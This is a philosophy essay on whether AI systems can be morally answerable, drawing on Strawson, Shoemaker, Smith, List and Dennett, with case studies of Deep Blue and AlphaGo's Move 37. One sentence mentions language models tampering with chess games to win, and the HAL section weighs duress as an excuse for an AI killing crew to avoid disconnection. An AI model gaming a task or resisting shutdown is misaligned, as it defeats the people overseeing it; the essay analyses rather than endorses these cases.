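# Can AI agents be morally answerable for what they do?

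## What it means to answer for an action

Moral responsibility is the standing of an agent who can deserve praise or blame for what it does. Philosophers have developed most of their theories of it with adult humans in mind. Other animals and very young children generally lack this standing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Computer programs now choose moves in games, drive cars and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, which raises the question of whether something people have built could also be morally responsible. Everyday talk about such programs mixes two kinds of criticism. Saying that a program played badly judges its skill, while seriously saying that it cheated is an accusation, which requires someone who can answer it.

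The difference between technical evaluation and moral criticism is easy to see in a human chess player. A technical evaluation judges how well an action serves a goal or meets a standard of skill. If she overlooks a simple threat and loses her queen, commentators call the move a blunder, but nobody has grounds to feel wronged. Moral criticism is an objection, addressed to the person who acted, that she wronged someone or broke a moral requirement. If she slips off to the toilet during a game and looks up the best reply on her phone, her moves are excellent, but her opponent has a moral complaint against her. She is also open to moral criticism if a kidnapper tells her he will kill a hostage unless she loses, and she believes him but plays to win because she wants the title. Her moves in that game may be flawless too.

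The kidnapper is the murderer, and the player could argue that nobody should ever give in to such people. It makes sense to expect an argument from her, but not from the chess clock. Whether an AI system is more like the player or the clock depends on what responsibility involves, which philosophers disagree about.

### Three senses of responsibility

In his 1996 essay "Two Faces of Responsibility", the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two things people mean when they call someone responsible. An action is attributable to an agent when it shows something about her, such as cruelty or indifference. Watson thought such actions disclose her "fundamental evaluative orientation", roughly where she stands on what matters. Accountability also involves making demands of one another and reacting badly when people flout them. Because those reactions can hurt, Watson held that they raise a question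 of fairness, which does not come up when we merely judge someone's character from her conduct. A man whose squalid upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others may be cruel and still have a claim to gentler treatment.

David Shoemaker added a sense between these two, first in an article, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and then in a 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. In his scheme, an agent is answerable when one can properly ask her for the reasons that justified her action. Talbert's (2016) review of the book explains how Shoemaker ties each sense to something people care about in one another. Attributability concerns character and goes with admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of someone's judgement. It requires that the agent could see the reasons for acting otherwise, so that one can ask her why she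 did this instead of that. Accountability concerns her regard for other people and goes with gratitude and anger. This anger carries a demand that the offender take up the point of view of the person she slighted, so Shoemaker thinks it is appropriate only toward those who can do so.

Shoemaker's example is a marriage. Each year Martha hints more forcefully about the anniversary present she would like, and George misses the hints and brings carnations, her least favourite flower. She gives up hinting and is quietly disappointed. In another version, she finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker holds that the carnations make George answerable, because he has fallen short of what Martha hoped for, while the affairs make him accountable, because he has broken a demand that defines the relationship. With a small change, the carnations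 can also illustrate attributability. Suppose that George never weighed one flower against another and simply does not care about anniversaries. It would be fair to call him inattentive even if there were no reasons to ask him about.

A person can also be responsible in one sense but not another, which is Shoemaker's main reason for separating the senses. On his account, a psychopath can earn our disdain for his cruelty but is neither answerable nor accountable, because he is largely unable to see other people's interests as reasons for anything. Some people at the high-functioning end of the autism spectrum may be able to compare reasons well but have difficulty with the empathy that accountability requires. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities judge moral questions poorly but can feel what they have done to somebody. If Shoemaker is right, asking whether a machine is responsible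 involves three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Angela Smith (2012) argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, to call someone responsible for something is to say that one could, in principle, demand that she justify it. Such a demand makes sense only for things that reflect her judgements about what counts as a reason. These include her deliberate choices and, often, what she fears, notices or forgets. They do not include her height, which she might be able to explain but could not sensibly be asked to justify.

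Smith replies that George is the same whether Martha keeps her disappointment to herself or finally shouts that she can't stand carnations. "He's the same guy, doing the same thing, in the same way," she writes, so Martha's reaction cannot settle what sort of responsibility he bears. In Smith's view, the affairs deserve more anger because they are worse. She uses a different case to argue that attributability is not a separate sense of responsibility. A man fails to visit a friend who is in hospital after a terrible accident, and someone calls him a coward, but takes the word back on learning that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. If explaining behaviour were enough for this sort of responsibility, the word would still apply, because the disorder explains his behaviour very well. Smith concludes that we apply words like "coward" only to people we already regard as answerable.

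Smith's argument about George seems right, because how a wife reacts is poor evidence about what kind of agent her husband is. The argument has less force in the case of the psychopath, where the difference lies in what the agent can do, not in how anyone responds to him. Smith and Shoemaker also disagree about a mother who still cares for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her attachment reveals something about her even though it isn't based on any reasons she could offer. Smith suspects that the reasons lie in the history she shares with her son, since a woman who gave him up at birth would probably not feel such an attachment, but Smith admits that she cannot prove it.

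Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith using an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. It can be appropriate to ask someone "Why?" even when the honest reply is that there is no answer. So the mother may be answerable even if she has nothing to say, or can only admit that she had no good reason.

### Excuse and exemption

People who do harm can escape blame in two quite different ways. The distinction goes back to the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), which set the direction for most later work on responsibility. Earlier writers had argued mainly about punishment and whether anyone could deserve it if prior causes fix everything we do. Strawson turned instead to the feelings of people who deal with one another directly, such as gratitude, resentment and hurt. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to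 help me, Strawson observed, it may hurt as much as if they did it in contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. We resent the ill will or indifference that an act expresses, which philosophers call its quality of will.

Some pleas, such as "He didn't know", "he was pushed" and "they left him no alternative", show that the act expressed nothing of the sort. Someone who accepts such a plea drops the resentment over this one injury but still treats the other person as a full participant in moral life. Accepting a plea such as "he's only a child" means no longer demanding goodwill from that being in the ordinary way, perhaps for good. The first kind of plea is now called an excuse and the second an exemption, terms that come from a 1987 essay by Watson. If the kidnapper's message never reached the chess player, she has an excuse because she didn't know, but she will be as answerable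 as ever tomorrow. A two-year-old who snatches a queen off the board during a game is exempt and needs no excuse.

According to Strawson, when we regard someone as exempt, we move from taking part in a relationship with him to an "objective attitude", in which he becomes something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include pity, fear or some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, forgiveness and real argument. Strawson wrote of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and that we can at most pretend to reason with him.

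We cannot tell whether something is responsible just from whether people manage it or resent it. Strawson pointed out that we can take the objective attitude even to normal adults, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity. So the fact that engineers retrain and restrict an AI system does not show that the system is exempt. Nor does swearing at a frozen laptop show that the laptop is responsible.

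Philosophers dispute whether there is some further fact behind these attitudes. Surveying the field in *Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2020) reports that several interpreters read Strawson as making responsible agency depend on whether it is appropriate for others to hold the agent responsible, and not on any independent fact. Critics reply that this would put a community's habits of blame beyond criticism simply because they are its habits. R. Jay Wallace, who defends a version of the view, answers that those habits contain a commitment to fairness, which limits whom we may blame. On such a view, examining a machine's workings would not be enough to decide whether it is responsible. We would also have to ask whether resentment towards it could be fitting, and widespread anger at chatbots would not settle that.

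Shoemaker thinks that the anger that goes with accountability aims to make the offender appreciate what he has done, and that this rules out aiming it at a psychopath. Talbert questions this, because people feel angry at hardened torturers who will never listen, and at the dead, and the anger does not seem misplaced. He suggests that there may be a kind of blame that responds simply to unjustifiable cruelty from another intelligent being, whether or not that being could ever join in a moral conversation. If he is right, an agent that cannot converse about right and wrong could still be open to some kind of blame, though not to the demand for a justification.

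### Reasons why and reasons for which

To ask for a justification is to ask about reasons, but the word "reason" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Sandis (2021) distinguishes them in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* with an example about oversleeping. If I miss a lecture because I overslept, my oversleeping is a reason why I missed it, but not a reason for which I missed it, because I did not treat it as a point in favour of staying away. If I keep oversleeping and see my doctor about it, however, oversleeping is a consideration I act on. Similarly, a chess player may lose a game because she slept for four hours, and in the same game give up a pawn because doing so opens a line for her rook. She could cite only the second of these reasons in defence of a move.

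Hubbs makes a similar point with sneezing. Someone in a sneezing fit who is asked why he keeps sneezing may answer that sneezing evolved to ward off pathogens. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't justify his sneezing, because he didn't sneeze to get that benefit. By contrast, a diner who refuses bacon and mentions her allergy is giving her reason, because she refuses it based on what she thinks it would do to her. Hubbs also contrasts a puppy that destroys a couch with a person who does the same. It makes sense to be angry at the puppy, scold it and train it, but not to demand that it justify itself.

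Sandis finds the reasons why robots behave as they do in their programming, which sets up how they will respond, and in their surroundings, which trigger the response. He asks whether robots can also act in the light of considerations that they take to favour what they are doing. He thinks this matters because people may hand important decisions over to machines, and would want them to make those decisions for reasons.

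A complete causal account of a program's move, covering its training and the position on the board, would explain why the move occurred but would not settle Sandis's question either way. Human actions have causes too, and Sandis assumes only that the reasons for which someone acts are at most some of the reasons why she acts.

Asking an agent why it acted does not reliably reveal its reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral judgements mostly come from quick intuitions and that people supply the reasoning afterwards. Smith accepts the finding but replies that the quick intuition may itself contain a judgement about reasons. Even so, a person's fluent justification is only weak evidence that they acted for the reasons it gives, so the difficulty is not specific to language models.

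### Minimal agents and responsible ones

What would a being need in order to count as one of those we can ask? The most widely used answer in debates about machines comes from work on companies and states. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, asked whether an organisation could be an agent in its own right, and they set three conditions that any agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible for a choice. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes them in full. In plainer words they are:

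- **Normative significance.** The choice matters morally, so that the agent could act well or badly in making it.
- **Judgmental capacity.** The agent understands enough, and can find out enough, to judge which of its options are right and which are wrong.
- **Relevant control.** It is up to the agent which option it takes.

Most accounts of responsibility share three requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): the person helped to cause the outcome, could consider the consequences, and was free to act without outside compulsion. But someone could foresee every consequence of an act without grasping that anything was wrong with it. The further requirement of judgmental capacity is meant to rule out such cases. List's later restatement, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires that the agent be able to respond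 appropriately to its judgements as well as form them.

Being an agent at all takes much less. Under List's definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both together. For example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes there. Many animals and robots can satisfy this definition, and so can a well-organised firm. List uses Johannes Himmelreich's phrase "merely minimal agent" for something that can act this way but does not count as a bearer of responsibility.

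The two-year-old at the chessboard is a minimal agent because he acts on beliefs and desires. He sees the white queen, wants it, works out that he can reach it from a chair, climbs up and takes it. Taking it may matter a great deal to the players, and nobody is forcing him to do it. But he lacks judgmental capacity, so he cannot consider whether taking the queen is unfair to anyone. He may know that his mother will be cross, but that is a prediction about her, not a judgement about what he did. The players can say no to him and move the board out of reach, but they cannot sensibly ask him to defend himself.

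List thinks that an AI system could in principle get further than the child. Companies already have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on the result. This makes some of them what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that people can challenge their actions with moral reasons and get reasons back. List sees nothing about electronic hardware that would prevent the same in a machine, though he wrote that existing systems did not yet meet the conditions. He also denies that a machine becomes a responsible agent just because no human seems to answer for a harm, a situation known as a responsibility gap. A hurricane, likewise, does not become responsible for the damage it causes when no person is responsible.

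Dai is more sceptical because she doubts that AI systems have enough control over what they do. She allows that one could make a case for a language model, since it faces a choice between better and worse each time it produces text and can perhaps tell which is which. But a system might represent one action as better than another and still be unable to take the better one. She argues that AI systems lack this ability for many kinds of harm. She disputes whether machines meet List's conditions, not the conditions themselves, so her objection has to be tested on particular systems and particular acts.

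Answerability is the sense of responsibility to test for. Shoemaker counts it as one kind among three and Smith as the only kind, so both would accept that an answerable machine is responsible in some real sense. They would also agree that a flaw in its play does not establish this, and neither does the harm it causes. That leaves three separate questions to ask whenever a machine does something that people object to:

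1. Did the action fail by a technical standard?
2. Did it wrong anyone?
3. Is the doer the kind of agent that one can ask to justify it?

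## Deep Blue and credit without blame

Deep Blue was a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It is a simple case to start with because it only played chess. It is also an odd one, because people who would never blame it for anything have willingly credited it with beating Kasparov.

Deep Blue first played Kasparov in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions, but Kasparov won three of the rest and drew the other two. IBM then doubled the machine's speed, hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on its chess full-time, and arranged a rematch in New York in May 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes all six games of the rematch. Kasparov won the first and lost the second. After three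 draws he blundered on the seventh move of the last game and resigned within the hour, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½ points to 2½.

Deep Blue chose its moves by combining a search with a scoring function. The search started from the position on the board and worked through the legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, the replies to those, and so on to a limited depth. The scoring function gave each position at the end of a line a number, based on factors such as which pieces each side had left and how safe the kings were. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each player would always pick the move that was best for that player, and played the move that led to the highest score it could guarantee. The 1997 machine scored about 200 million positions a second, but anything even slightly beyond the depth of its search had no effect on its choice.

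The designers knew exactly how this procedure worked but could say little about particular moves. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview after the first match, an IBM publicist suggested that they explain some moves from game one. Murray Campbell answered that this was hard because each move came from something like "a 20 billion move search". Feng-hsiung Hsu added that they could see only one line of moves.

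### A bug and a quiet bishop move

Two of Deep Blue's decisions in the 1997 match have attracted the most explanation. The first came near the end of game one, which Kasparov was winning. On its 44th move Deep Blue made a rook move that lost at once, and the IBM team resigned a move later. According to Hsu's 2002 book *Behind Deep Blue*, which the chess forum contributor BB+ quotes in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the program had chosen a different rook move that would have prolonged the game, but a bug made it play this one. The same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match. Joseph Hoane, the team's programmer, fixed it that night. Campbell gave a similar account in a UALR Public Radio broadcast (2014), saying that the program had switched at the last second to a random bad move.

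Nobody seems to dispute the bug, but people disagree about how it affected Kasparov. Boyd (2015) reports the statistician Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the strange move for "a sign of superior intelligence" and lost his confidence. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) treats this as speculation, and the people who were there give it little support. Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant after the game, in which his opponent had played just as he expected. Michael Khodarkovsky, who was on Kasparov's team, and his co-author Shamkovich also recall in *A new era* that the machine played game one the way they were used to seeing computers play.

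The bug fully explains the rook move but does not give a reason for making it. In Sandis's terms, it is only a reason why the rook went there. Deep Blue's search had found nothing to recommend the move, so there was no plan behind it for anyone to find.

People also make moves without a reason. Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov blundered in the last game by playing two standard moves in the wrong order. If so, he had no reason for his move either. But they describe the horror on his face when he realised what he had done, and he told the press afterwards that he was ashamed of his performance. With Deep Blue, Hoane had to notice that something had gone wrong.

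Kasparov became suspicious because of Deep Blue's very good play in game two. Around move 36, Deep Blue could have brought its queen forward to win some pawns. The Independent's chess column reported that everyone expected it to, since computers had a reputation for being greedy. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns and moved a bishop to the centre, which kept Kasparov's pieces shut in. He resigned on move 45. By the next day, people analysing the game on the internet had found that he could have drawn it, and The Independent printed a line in which Black forces the draw by giving check repeatedly.

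After game three, Kasparov suggested to the audience that human players might have been making moves for the machine. He said he knew how computers played chess, and that a computer that could find the bishop move, which he thought only the best players in the world would find, should not have missed an easy draw a few moves later.

Schaeffer and Plaat reply that chess programmers found nothing mysterious in this. By their account, Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on the bishop move instead of the usual three. The score for the queen move fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the pawns. The bishop move kept the gains without giving him that play. The machine could search deep enough to find all this, but not quite deep enough to find the draw. They also point out that Kasparov missed the draw himself, so perhaps it wasn't so easy to find.

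Some details remain in dispute. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the fifteen-minute pause at move 35, two moves before the bishop move, and list it among the things that worried them. Corbit, in *Deep Blue*, later gave the position to another chess program, which also chose the bishop move. This shows that a machine can find the move without help, but doesn't prove that Deep Blue did. A TIME article suggests that the bug may have caused the surprising move in game two, but Hsu says Hoane had fixed it the night before.

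Kasparov's team demanded printouts of the machine's calculations. *IBM's Chess Players* (Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008) reports that IBM refused to publish them during the match, then offered to give the printouts for game two to an independent computer scientist. According to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, IBM denied cheating, said people had intervened only between games, and later published the logs. Schaeffer and Plaat call Kasparov's accusation unsubstantiated.

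Kasparov's accusation was a moral criticism of the people from IBM. Campbell said it made him livid. If it had been true, the people feeding in the moves would have wronged Kasparov, and the computer would have been no more at fault than a phone that a player uses to look up the best reply.

### Dennett's argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued that a chess computer could not be at fault in this way. He drafted *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996) less than two weeks after the first match, for a book about HAL, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The finished essay (republished online by the MIT Press as Dennett, 2020) begins with the legal idea of a guilty mind. To be guilty of a crime, a person must have had a purpose or belief that makes the act culpable, or must have been negligent. The law does not require any feelings,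 so a person who kills in cold blood can still be guilty of murder.

Dennett thinks that many computer programs have purposes and beliefs of a skeletal kind. He calls something an intentional system if we can predict and explain its behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it, which means treating it as having beliefs and desires and as doing what is rational in the light of them. Deep Blue's opponents could hardly avoid taking this stance, since no human can follow billions of positions. They could much more easily suppose that the machine wanted a certain pawn, knew that a knight was guarding it and would therefore go after the knight. Kasparov took this stance when he wrote, shortly after losing, that Deep Blue had shown "a very human sense of danger". The stance works badly for the rook move in game one, because someone reasoning from Deep Blue's aims would have predicted the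 other rook move.

In the opening game of the 1996 match, Kasparov was fiercely attacking Deep Blue's king when the machine captured a stray pawn away from the attack. Nobody else had worked out that it had time to do this, and Dennett says that Campbell would never have dared to consider it. He concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov in that game. We may congratulate the designers, just as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers and parents on his victory in the match, though they didn't beat Deep Blue themselves.

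Blaming Deep Blue is harder to justify. Dennett writes that "cheating is literally unthinkable to a computer like Deep Blue", and that a player confined to the chessboard has no other way of doing wrong. This makes the machine the best candidate for the role of "responsible opponent", but that role falls short of full moral responsibility. To show what more is needed, he imagines a grandmaster who secretly throws a game to save a life, to spare a loved one humiliation or to keep a promise. We might well blame a human player who failed to throw the game for such a reason.

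Deep Blue would need to know far more about the world before it could face such a choice. According to Dennett, it would also need higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. The grandmaster has to recognise that she wants to win and decide not to let that desire determine what she does this time. Deep Blue monitored itself to some extent by avoiding searching the same line twice, but its designers had built that in as a fixed policy. It could not discuss the themes in its own play or criticise the settings that governed its search. In his draft, Dennett admitted he had found no good source on how the machine worked and asked his editor to correct him if he was wrong. He seems to have been right, because the IBM team adjusted the settings between games.

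Two parts of this argument conflict. If a grandmaster can do wrong by winning, then a legal move can be wrong, and Deep Blue could make legal moves. If the kidnapper had threatened to kill his hostage unless Deep Blue lost, its winning moves would have done as much harm as those of the human player who ignored him. So being limited to chess moves does not explain why we wouldn't blame Deep Blue. A better explanation is that it could not have understood this threat or any other, which makes it exempt, not just excused. The remark about cheating is also true only of machines built like Deep Blue, since some later language models have tampered with chess games to win.

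Losing on purpose would not by itself have changed this. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis mention that in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL's programmers set it to lose half its chess games to keep the astronauts interested. That is a kind reason for losing, but it is the programmers' reason. An engineer could likewise have given Deep Blue a switch marked "hostage" that made it play badly. The grandmaster in Dennett's example, by contrast, loses because she understands what winning would do to someone.

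### HAL's excuses

HAL interests Dennett because it seems to have the higher-order states that Deep Blue lacks. It remarks that it has never seen anything like this, which involves noticing that something is new as well as reacting to it. It complains that it cannot get rid of a suspicion. When it assures the astronaut Dave that it is enthusiastic about the mission, it is hard to tell whether HAL is sincere. Dennett observes that a being can mean such a thing only if it could also say it without meaning it.

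That makes HAL a candidate for blame, so it also makes sense to ask whether HAL has a defence. Dennett considers the following:

- **Insanity.** A blown fuse or the strain of the mission could have upset something like HAL's emotions. He thinks this would diminish its responsibility, as it does in a human being.
- **Brainwashing.** HAL's training might have left it unable to think for itself. The test is whether new evidence and arguments could still move it, a capacity that philosophers call reasons-responsiveness.
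- **Duress.** HAL knew that the astronauts planned to disconnect it, and may have killed in self-defence.

Duress, unlike the other two, applies to an agent who is thinking clearly and has an overwhelming reason to do something terrible. Dennett would tell a jury that disconnecting HAL was closer to assault than to murder, since Dave removed its memory units without smashing them. But HAL may not have known that it could wake up again, and that ignorance may be excusable. HAL may also have believed that the mission, which mattered to it more than anything, would fail without it.

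In Strawson's terms, insanity and brainwashing are reasons to stop arguing with HAL and start treating it as a patient, whereas a plea of duress is part of arguing with HAL. Deep Blue needs none of these defences, because it has no guilt for them to lessen. A blown fuse could lessen HAL's guilt only if HAL would otherwise have been guilty. The bug in game one is only a reason not to judge Deep Blue's understanding of chess by that rook move.

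### Two kinds of credit

If Deep Blue cannot be guilty, it may not deserve credit for winning either. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote Dennett's claim that it does deserve the credit, and reply that people contributed a good deal to its wins. Under the match rules, the human operator could offer or accept a draw, or resign, without consulting the computer. In the fifth game of the 1996 match, Kasparov offered a draw, the operator declined "in the interests of science", and Deep Blue lost. Nick De Firmian, one of the grandmasters whom IBM recruited for the rematch, said that he had set the opening moves for both of the machine's wins in 1997, and that it had a large advantage in those games before it began to "think".

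Kasparov had advisers as well, and three computers in his hotel suite. So the credit for the match results should probably go to more people than Dennett suggests. This objection doesn't apply to Dennett's example of the captured pawn, though, because no operator or grandmaster supplied that move.

But this is credit for skill. A human chess player can earn one sort of credit for a brilliant move and another for resisting a chance to cheat. Deep Blue earned only the first sort. Nobody praised it for never cheating, because it could not have cheated. Its play also drew plenty of criticism, with commentators making fun of its clumsier moves and analysts faulting it for allowing the draw in game two. Deep Blue therefore gets both credit and discredit by technical standards, and neither by moral standards. It seems to get credit without blame only if we use technical standards for credit and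 moral standards for blame.

Even if the pawn capture showed what sort of player Deep Blue was, that would not make the move attributable to the machine in Watson's sense. Watson was thinking of where an agent stands on what matters in life, and Deep Blue's scoring function ranked only chess positions. Chess players did talk about its style, and the chess master David Levy told Maclean's (1996) that it played like Bobby Fischer. But calling its play fearless describes how it captured pawns and does not show that the machine had any courage.

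### Borrowed beliefs and free choices

A different objection, associated with John Searle, is that Deep Blue never had any beliefs or desires of its own. The word "milk" on a shopping list refers to milk only because people use it that way. Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, and they call it derived when it comes from users, as it does here. Similarly, a pattern of bits inside Deep Blue stood for a bishop only because engineers had arranged for it to do so. The machine's apparent desire to win was the engineers' desire, which they had written into a scoring function. On this view, the engineers should get the credit after all.

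Dennett would reject the contrast between real beliefs and borrowed ones. List (2024) explains in *Can AI systems have free will?* that, for Dennett, something is an agent if treating it as one is useful enough in explaining its behaviour. List adds an argument of his own against critics who say that AI systems are just mechanical devices. We can describe a person as a mass of neurons, and it can still be true that she votes for a party because she likes its policies. Likewise, describing a program's algorithm doesn't rule out a true description of its goals. This is a good answer to the worry about mechanism, but it doesn't explain where the program's symbols get their meaning.

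The objection is weaker against Deep Blue's beliefs than against its desires. Its engineers decided which bits would stand for Kasparov's pawn, but none of them had judged that the pawn was safe to take. Similarly, parents who teach a child to speak have not thought of everything she will say. But the aim of winning did come from the engineers, and Deep Blue had no means of questioning it. Dennett points to the same limitation when he demands higher-order intentionality, and one can accept that demand without deciding where meaning comes from.

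List has also used Dennett's approach to ask whether AI systems could have free will. He says that something has free will if it acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, we should ask whether we need to see it as a choosing agent to explain it well. A deterministic program could pass this test. Its circuits may allow only one next step, but a description of its beliefs and goals leaves out the exact state of the circuits, so it may be compatible with several actions.

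In List's opinion, a chess computer does not pass the test for free will. We can say that it chooses the best move, but we can describe it equally well without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. He compares it to a thermostat. Deep Blue fits this description less well than a textbook chess program would. Hsu told Scientific American that because the machine searched many lines in parallel, it might behave differently when it met the same position again. The position alone therefore did not fix the move, though this does not amount to freedom. List also accepts that the case for free will gets stronger when a system becomes too complex to explain in any other way. The designers' difficulty in explaining Deep Blue's moves suggests that it was closer to that point than a thermostat is.

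Even if Deep Blue had free will in this modest sense, List would not call it morally responsible, because he also requires a capacity for moral judgement. Dennett's requirement of beliefs about one's own beliefs is different, because a being could meet it without any idea that some acts are wrong. But Dennett does not think self-reflection is enough either. He says HAL would also need at least some understanding or empathy about the human condition, which Deep Blue lacked.

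The closest anyone came to asking Deep Blue for its reasons was Kasparov's demand for the printouts, which he had to make to IBM. A printout might reasonably explain why the bishop went to the centre of the board, but it could not explain why Deep Blue would keep trying to win when a hostage's life was at stake. A human player who did that would owe an answer even without having one, as Hubbs's account allows. Deep Blue would not owe one, because it could not understand what the question was about.

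## AlphaGo's Move 37 and praise for a move nobody foresaw

Deep Blue's designers wrote down what made a chess position good and left the machine to search for moves that led to one. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, learned to evaluate positions through practice, and its most famous move, Move 37, looked like a mistake to the experts watching. Nobody had thought of the move beforehand, so it is hard to say who deserves praise for it.

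In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture each other's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are far more moves to choose from. Simpson's *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* gives an average of about 250 possible moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a typical game length of 150 moves, compared with 80. A search like Deep Blue's would therefore work poorly in Go.

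### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo around two neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* calls them the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the program can focus on the moves most worth examining. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

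AlphaGo combined the two in a tree search. Starting from the position on the board, it followed an imagined line of play, favouring moves that the policy network rated highly and moves that had turned out well in earlier lines. When it reached a position it had not examined before, it estimated the chance of winning from there and used the result to update its estimate for every move in that line. A highly rated move's advantage shrank each time the search tried it, so the search also tried unlikely moves. After following many thousands of such lines, AlphaGo played the move it had explored most.

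AlphaGo first learned to predict strong players' moves from thousands of games between human experts. It then played thousands of games against different versions of itself, adjusting its parameters to favor moves that tended to win.

The designers also had to decide what would count as success. People often try to win at Go by a large margin, partly because it is satisfying and partly because a big lead is usually safe. The designers had AlphaGo maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Simpson explains that it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. He thinks this helps explain why some of its moves looked so strange.

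### The move and its reception

In March 2016, AlphaGo played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the first game. On move 37 of the second, it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, placing a black stone diagonally next to one of Lee's white stones. Players normally make this move closer to the edge, because pressing down from the fifth line tends to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Cade Metz of Wired, quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016), wrote that AlphaGo was in effect abandoning a group of stones elsewhere to play there.

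Simpson collects the experts' reactions from a documentary about the match. One commentator called the move "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous year and was now a judge. He recalled his shock at a move that people never play: "It's just bad; we don't know why; it's just bad." Dean (2026) reports in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. Lee lost the game, and AlphaGo won the match four games to one.

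Some observers thought the game was still balanced long after Move 37, but later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. Fan Hui came to admire how it made all the earlier stones work together. The engineers checked AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move and found it was about 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind. "Surely AlphaGo is creative," he said. One of the engineers, however, called AlphaGo "obviously just some computer program".

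The move was a great success by technical standards. It wronged nobody, since Lee had agreed to play a strong opponent and AlphaGo kept to the rules. The remaining question is what kind of agent made the move, and in this case people have approached that question by asking who deserves the praise.

### Hussain's argument

In a 2023 conference paper on whether machines can deserve praise or blame, Hussain used Move 37 as his case study. He argues that the programmers cannot deserve praise for the move, because they neither intended nor imagined it. The program seems an odd thing to praise. But Hussain finds it counterintuitive that nobody could deserve praise for such an exciting move, and he adds that the surprise came from a property of the algorithm. He concludes that someone or something deserves praise, and that further scrutiny is needed to determine who or what.

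If the programmers and the program are the only candidates for praise, Hussain must give up at least one of his premises, because he cannot rule out both and still insist that somebody deserves it.

The claim about the programmers is doubtful, because people often deserve credit for things they did not foresee. A rose breeder who spends years crossing plants for new colours cannot picture every flower that will come up. She still deserves some credit for a magnificent one, because she wanted something like it and went about it sensibly. Similarly, the DeepMind team wanted a program that would find strong moves, including moves they could not have found themselves. Requiring foresight would also excuse too many people. A company that sold a dangerous machine could escape blame for any accident it had not imagined in detail.

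How the result came about seems to matter more. If Deep Blue's accidental rook move had happened to win, the IBM team would have been lucky and would have deserved no credit for it. Move 37 came from a process that DeepMind had designed to find good moves and that was working properly.

Alan Turing expected machines to surprise their makers in this way. Open TDM's *AlphaGo and Computer Creativity* quotes him as writing that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". A teacher can take some credit for a pupil's success without knowing how the pupil did it.

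But the engineers' credit for building AlphaGo is different from credit for seeing that a stone belonged on the fifth line, which none of them had seen. Even for the program, they deserve credit mainly for putting it together well. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the algorithms contained no genuinely new insights, and the program combined known techniques with "superb software engineering". Dean, who lectures on AlphaGo at Cornell, likewise says most of its parts are familiar to her students.

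Google wrote after the match that "AlphaGo is really a human achievement". This is a fair description of the program, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so. Google also gave Lee some of the credit, because he and the team had pushed each other toward new ideas. The experts whose games AlphaGo trained on probably deserve a share too.

### Admiring a move and praising its author

Hussain's intuition that somebody must deserve praise does not hold for all good moves. Suppose a beginner's sleeve knocks a stone onto the board in a friendly game, it lands on exactly the right point, and her opponent lets it stand. The move is as good as if a champion had played it. Onlookers could admire it and work out why it was strong, but the beginner would deserve no praise.

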